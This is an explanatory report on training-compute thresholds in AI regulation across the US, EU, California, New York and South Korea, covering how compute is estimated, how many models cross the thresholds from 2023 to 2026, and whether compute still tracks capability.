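Training-compute thresholds restrict what developers do with AI chips, rather than who can buy them, as export controls do. On 30 October 2023, two weeks after BIS rewrote its chip limits, President Biden signed an executive order that set the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations. EU lawmakers agreed on 10^25 that December. California, New York and South Korea later adopted 10^26.

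### Estimating training compute

Developers train a language model on text divided into tokens. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and for these P should count only the parameters in use.

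Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.8 times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips it used by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of H100 chip time. If the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed, the total was 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first estimate.

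The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters only near a threshold. For example, a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP but used 30% more has used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

The choice of what to count can affect a model's compute total more than the arithmetic does. The EU total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that it uses to teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain much of a large model's ability without the large model's training compute counting toward its total.

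Unlike TPP, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Chips such as the H100 process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can reach the same threshold with about half the chip time.

### The American order of 2023

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), contained three thresholds:

- **10^26 operations** for training any model.
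- **10^23 operations** for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.
- **10^20 operations per second** for a computing cluster in one data centre with fast internal connections.

A company above either training threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its protections against model theft, and the results of its safety tests. These tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The owner of a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order did not prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model.

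The cluster threshold equals the combined 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to report would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, enough for a reportable training run. The two general thresholds were therefore reasonably consistent with each other.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised biology models need much less compute. Heim and Koessler doubted that compute was a good measure for such models, because researchers had little evidence on how the models' abilities grow with compute, and data quality seemed to matter more. Specialised models also needed about a hundred times less compute than general ones, so many more organisations could afford to train one.

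These numbers were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed reporting rule, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 instead directs agencies to identify frontier models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities and asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

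### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A model falls into the stricter "systemic risk" class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers later amended other parts of the Act, but the number is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

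A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can restrict access to a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

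A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply the evidence, such as test scores, and carry out the duties while it waits for a decision. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe will not succeed, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the risk is absent.

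That argument should become easier to make for a model of a given size as the best models improve. The European Commission does not consider "high-impact capabilities" a fixed level, so the legal test can change while the threshold that triggers it stays at 10^25. The right to contest can correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time and at the developer's expense.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the stricter class. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, lists some of the criteria the Commission must weigh, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can use this power to cover models that the threshold misses, but it first has to learn that they deserve attention.

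### Lower thresholds in the 2025 guidelines

In July 2025, the Commission's guidelines added a number that the AI Act lacked, a compute threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

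Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had proposed 10^22 in its draft. The Commission raised the number tenfold after deciding that several of the small models it had used as examples were academic research projects, unrepresentative of the commercial models the Act was meant for.

The figure of 10^23 is based on a parameter count in the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute threshold and the parameter count classify some of these models differently. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and fell below the new threshold, while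 one with 600 million parameters was above it.

The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech or play chess does not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

They also contain a relative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on a given amount of new data takes more compute. It expected few companies to reach the threshold at first.

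If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. If the developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B had kept its compute figures secret, a company modifying the model would then exceed the threshold with a quarter of the compute it could have used had the figures been known.

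### California, New York and South Korea

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

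The cost condition would have automatically raised the minimum training compute for a covered model as computing got cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chip time in 2024, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to a narrower bill.

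Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but dropped the cost condition. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

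SB 53 therefore uses compute to select models and revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations and, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes, a dollar threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version closely follows California's law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. However, it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

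South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, left the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree set it at 10^26 operations and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer of a system that meets the threshold and these conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

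| Rule | Training threshold, in operations | Main consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction and security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary | In use |
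| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown and no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published reports and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 and other conditions | Risk management and reports to the ministry | In effect since January 2026 |

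### How regulators chose 10^25 and 10^26

The largest well-known model of 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes 10^26 FLOP as roughly five times that amount, which implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The EU set its threshold at the nearest power of ten below that estimate, 10^25, and the United States chose the nearest one above, 10^26.

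The two thresholds had different aims. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. The American threshold applied to the next generation. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, while GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and a few others were probably above 10^25. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it crosses the tenfold gap between the thresholds in about 20 months.

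Heim and Koessler also classify the options by position relative to the frontier rather than by danger. In 2024, they placed models above the frontier at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, models at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and models just below it at 10^24 to 10^25. A regulator could start at any of these levels, depending on how cautious it wanted to be. Models above the frontier have the least predictable abilities, and including those below it adds a margin of safety.

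None of this identifies an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. In 1995, the Stanford researchers had asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do each military job. Neither the EU nor the United States published a comparable study of the minimum compute needed to train a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

Such a study would have been difficult. A model's average error falls smoothly as compute rises, but some abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Its small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other abilities appeared at other levels. Some researchers think these jumps come from how tests are scored, since a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for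 getting closer. But often only an exact answer is useful, and whatever the cause of the jumps, a regulator could not have known in advance where a dangerous ability would appear.

Officials had chosen the early computer thresholds in much the same way. Basing a threshold on the leading products is a reasonable way to find the models people understand least, but it gives no reason to keep that threshold once those products are ordinary.

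### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators needed an easy way to decide which models to examine, and that compute was the best one available. It can be measured before a model's release, outsiders can check it, and it tracks the cost of training. They estimated that training a model with 10^25 operations took about $7 million of chip time, so a threshold at that level would not affect most universities and small companies. Their estimate is well below the Commission's figure of tens of millions, partly because they assumed a low rental price for chips.

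They compare this to screening in other fields. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a polluted site, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. For AI, the fuller study would consist of capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. A developer might have to protect a new model against theft as a precaution, but could relax that protection if the tests found little danger.

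Their proposal also does not apply the threshold to most AI law. A hiring system can discriminate regardless of its training compute, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Rules for those harms should either apply to every model or depend on how people use the system.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter answers most complaints about over-inclusion, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold can pass the later tests. It does much less about under-inclusion, because a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations falls below the threshold and never reaches those tests. Other laws may cover some of its harms, and the EU can designate it, but SB 53 gives California no power to add a model below the threshold. The first filter therefore needs to be low enough to catch most dangerous models.

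### Reports, duties and bans

How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Heim and Koessler suggest that crude measures should trigger only requirements that impose little burden and can be reversed, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds or better measures. Under the American order, a developer of a harmless model would have lost only some staff time writing reports, and the government would have gained information it could not easily get elsewhere, so even a crude threshold was defensible.

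The EU duties are heavier than the American ones because developers have to reduce risks as well as report them. Heim and Koessler thought that compute alone should not decide which safeguards a company must adopt, and wanted the Act's codes of practice to vary them according to test results. The right to contest the presumption also makes a crude threshold more tolerable. Yet the EU threshold is ten times lower than the American one, which is the opposite of what Heim and Koessler's principle suggests if the two numbers are considered alone.

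SB 1047 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing models above its 10^26 threshold if they posed an unreasonable risk. Other models above the threshold could still have been released. The dispute was mainly about how a company could judge that risk and what liability it would face if it judged wrongly, and a more accurate compute threshold would not have settled it.

The Miotti and Aguirre proposals for international agreements would ban training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, whatever its purpose or test results. Such a limit has to be more accurate than a reporting threshold, because later testing can't reverse a ban on a useful and harmless model. Lowering the limit to keep up with algorithmic progress could also outlaw training runs that companies had already planned or begun.

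## How many models cross the AI thresholds, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the only known model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 there were more than 30. Both figures come from *Data on AI Models*, a public database run by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Few developers disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders rely mostly on Epoch's estimates.

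### Counting the models

Epoch AI's published list has 33 models above 10^25. Its researchers found them by checking new releases from large developers, the top of the main test rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Four of the 33 had been announced by the end of 2023, and 21 by the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives slightly higher figures, with 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025.

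| Date | Known models above 10^25 FLOP | Known models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 21 to 24 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| September 2026 | At least 34 | At least 3 |

The count in the last row is a minimum because the newest models on Epoch AI's list in November 2026 still dated from mid-2025. The list also left out xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, although Epoch AI elsewhere describes that model's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

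Only 9 of the 33 estimates are fairly precise. For these, the developer published its compute or enough details to calculate it. One of the nine, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement. Of the other 24 estimates (73%), Epoch classes 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It included OpenAI's o3, for example, because OpenAI had the chips for a large enough training run and probably built o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

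For many of the low-precision models, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. It fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then used the curve to estimate compute for the others. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the model had used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

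Errors of this size matter because many models are close to the threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 13 are above 10^25 by less than a factor of three, and Epoch AI considers even the "confident" figures in its database accurate only to within a factor of three. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. If all 22 were above it, the mid-2025 count would be 55.

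The number of models with duties under the AI Act could also differ from Epoch's count. The Act covers only models offered in the EU, while Epoch counts models from anywhere. Epoch tries not to count versions of one model separately, but it lists both o1 and o3, which may share a base model. However, it cannot count unannounced models that companies use internally.

### The reports of 12 models

Two conflicting figures circulated in spring 2026, both attributed to Epoch. On 20 April, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported that 12 notable models had crossed 10^25. Less than two weeks later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* put the number above 30, a jump the company could not explain. By mid-May, the company was using 12 again.

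The apparent increase was not real growth, because Epoch had already counted more than 30 models in June 2025, ten months before the first report. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from exactly 12 developers, so the most likely explanation is that someone mistook the number of companies for the number of models.

The May report also gives the growth of frontier training compute as about 44-fold a year since 2023. This may be a decimal-point error, since Epoch's database gives 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Starting from GPT-4, three years of 44-fold growth would produce a training run of about 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, about 3,600 times larger than Grok 4's.

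### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (uncertainty range fourfold to sixfold). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

The crossing-time formula shows how long the EU threshold could have been expected to stay out of reach. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At fivefold growth, the time to reach 10^25 is

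t = log(10^25 / (3.15 × 10^23)) / log 5 = 2.15 years

or July 2022. GPT-4 crossed the threshold eight months after that, but it went well past it. Epoch estimates its compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a level the trend would have reached around the start of 2023, about two months before OpenAI released the model. The match is good but not an independent test, since GPT-4 is part of the data behind the trend.

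The same calculation from GPT-4 puts the crossing of 10^26 FLOP in March 2024, but the first known model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch estimates that it used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the trend for that month. Developers train their largest models at intervals and make each one much bigger than the last, so a threshold can remain uncrossed for most of a year after the trend has passed it. A regulator who only counted models above 10^26 would have seen none for two years, then one at more than four times the threshold.

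Since Grok-3, known runs have fallen behind the trend. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, nine times Grok 4's. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are lower. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the same forum, explains how a company could reach such a figure. A company with 200,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, and three months of training at 40% of that speed comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This calculation estimates a company's capacity and isn't evidence that any company did a run of that size.

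The largest runs might have grown more slowly for several reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers spending much of their compute on experiments with better training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Developers also can't keep extending runs for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and that leading developers will reach this length around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would need a rapidly rising share of the world's chips.

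### When 10^26 became ordinary

In early 2025, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP were rare. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok-3, used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have exceeded the threshold that May, though Epoch's plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the estimates for 2026 are roughly right, Anthropic and probably OpenAI were by then training models with about ten times the threshold amount of compute. Models above 10^26 FLOP therefore went from rare to ordinary sometime between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

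The growth in the companies' computing power supports this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of those chips, running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. A hundredth of the total would reach the EU threshold in the same time.

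US officials had intended the 10^26 threshold to cover the next generation of models, but by the time California's law took effect in January 2026, leading developers were starting to train models above it routinely.

### The 2025 forecasts

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold through 2028. They projected the compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence. They also expected the number of models added to grow each year.

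Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a rival forecast a month later. It first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release and how their training runs will compare in size with the largest. It counts only models that involve a new training run, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built by further training V3, as one model.

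| Threshold and date | Forecast by | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning | 77 | 51 to 119 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| 10^26, start of 2027 | Epoch AI | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |

Epoch's range is wider partly because it comes from three scenarios. In the lowest, investment levels off after the data centres already under construction are finished. In the highest, investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

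The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable. Epoch's list gained 12 models in roughly the first half of 2025, or about two a month. Eighteen more months at that pace would bring the total to about 69 at the end of 2026, close to the middle estimate of 77. Even half that pace would give 51, the bottom of the range. These totals are extrapolated from an old rate, not counted, but they agree with what officials were hearing. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected "tens of models" to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

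The forecast for 10^26 is harder to defend. Epoch's own pages list three models above that level, and the outside estimates add one or two more, well short of the 12 at the low end of Kumar and Manning's range. Secrecy must explain some of the gap, because leading developers stopped publishing the details Epoch had used to calculate compute. But if companies did put more effort into training methods than into larger runs, as Transformer describes, some of the forecast models were never trained. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

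Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They expected the number of new models it catches to stay between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. In Epoch's middle scenario, the number of models close in size to the largest is also fairly small, rising to 11 a year by 2030. The forecasts are similar because a few companies have always made the largest models of the time.

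Epoch's list provides a small check on the forecast. After Grok-3, a relative threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that five models announced between then and mid-2025 exceeded it, and it has no estimate for four more. The threshold would therefore have covered between five and nine models in about four months, at least as many as the forecast implies.

The check also shows a weakness in the relative threshold, which one company can raise sharply with a single release. Before Grok-3, the largest model on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold. A new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have had duties if it was released the day before Grok-3, but not if it was released the day after.

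### Which companies the thresholds cover

The 33 models come from four countries, and three American companies made 19 of them.

| Country | Developers, with number of models | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

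Inflection had only about 70 employees in early 2024, but it had raised more than a billion dollars. Mistral and Zhipu were young companies with large investors. No university or charity is on the list.

One of the most ambitious public projects of 2026 shows how far such organisations still were from the threshold. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September what it described as the largest open training run in history. The non-profit relied on a gift of computing time from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and his wife. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, and its training data come to 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about

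6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

or a quarter of the EU threshold.

That margin is shrinking. Heim and Koessler estimated the chip time for a training run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024. The performance per dollar of AI chips has since risen by about 49% a year. If rental prices fell accordingly, the same run would cost less than $3 million at the end of 2026. A well-funded university laboratory or a medium-sized company could pay that, though it would also need the staff and data.

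California's revenue test exempts small developers from the heavier duties but not the lighter ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the lighter duties apply to any company that has "initiated the training" of a model above 10^26 operations, even if it has not finished.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, already covers many more models. Epoch knew of at least 324 above it in May 2025. In its database, Epoch attributed over half of such models to the United States and a quarter to China, and listed 45 from the EU and 41 from Britain.

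### Whether more models means over-inclusion

Some researchers would treat the growing count as a sign that the EU threshold is too low. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. By the 10-to-20 standard, the current threshold already covered too many models in mid-2025. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Inflection-2.5 and Aramco's Metabrain were each trained with less than 4% of the compute used for Grok 4, and few people would place them among the leading models of 2026.

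The opposing view is that a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one. If GPT-4 was capable enough in 2023 to warrant safety tests, an equally capable model warrants them in 2026, and there are now products from dozens of developers to test instead of one. Algorithmic progress strengthens this argument, since new models trained with compute at the threshold are more capable than old ones. Epoch concludes that governments need either more staff or a threshold that moves.

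For the EU, the first view fits the law better. The AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so each year a fixed presumption at 10^25 will catch more models that are less advanced than those. California's law is about catastrophic risk and makes no such comparison. A rising count there means more work for the state, but the threshold would be over-inclusive only if the added models could not cause serious harm, which we cannot tell from their number.

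The extra work is also smaller than the count suggests, because a regulator deals with companies. The 33 models came from 12 companies, several of which could use the same security measures and testing staff for every model they released. If many developers contested the EU's presumption and won, that would be more direct evidence that the threshold was catching models the Act was not written for.

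## Whether training compute still tracks capability, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can measure number drift by counting the models above a threshold. To measure metric drift, they have to find out how capable models are at a given amount of training compute, and whether this relationship changes over time or differs between developers.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that training compute predicts risk poorly and that fixed thresholds would probably fail. Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public ranking, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

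These comparisons overstate the case somewhat, because they compare parameters rather than training compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, Meta's model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, a fivefold difference in compute compared with a 22-fold difference in parameters. Meta's model still performed better.

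Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs. Other improvements, such as giving a model a search tool or letting it read a whole book before it answers, add little or nothing to training compute. The total also does not reflect safety training, so two models with the same compute have the same legal duties even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Training compute can also overstate a model's risk. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold for biological models sixfold but, in Hooker's view, did not pose a clearly different risk from earlier models.

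In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But they thought Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold, which is only to select models for closer study.

That reply does not cover dangerous models below the threshold. Hooker's examples would be a serious problem for the filter if small models came close to the best ones, but in 2024 they mostly did not. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, but neither was a leading model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on this ground, arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

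Training compute is still a fair guide to which models lead the field, but low compute does not reliably show that a model lacks a capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that high compute explains most of the performance of the top models, whose training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. It also found that the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score fell rapidly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions.

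### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic progress lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. They first combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods used to train it. The number k shows how much capability rises with compute alone. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With natural logarithms, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

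exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

or about six. The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute seems to add little capability, the formula credits more of the improvement to better methods. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

Other researchers get very different rates:

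- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, arrives at 16- to 60-fold. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates in October 2026 and got 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main one measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

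These rates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the gain. Gundlach's figure deliberately excludes gains from data. A regulator should include them, because cleaner training text also makes a model more capable. MIRI's figure describes developers catching up to a level of capability that others have already reached. They need less compute than the first developer did because they can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of better models.

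Similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. One measures training compute, one comes from the prices of open models, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models, one at a time and together, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They concluded that the most important improvements reduce compute by a larger factor in larger runs. For example, replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which almost all current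 language models use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of accuracy and 29 at a higher one. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for large runs are extrapolations. If they are right, small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than the usual estimates imply.

### What 10^25 FLOP in 2023 equals in 2026

The table shows how much compute a developer would need at the end of 2026 to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. Each figure is 10^25 divided by the yearly rate once for each of the three years. Tadepalli's row is the roughest estimate, because that rate mainly concerns running models rather than training them.

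| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent in 2026, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
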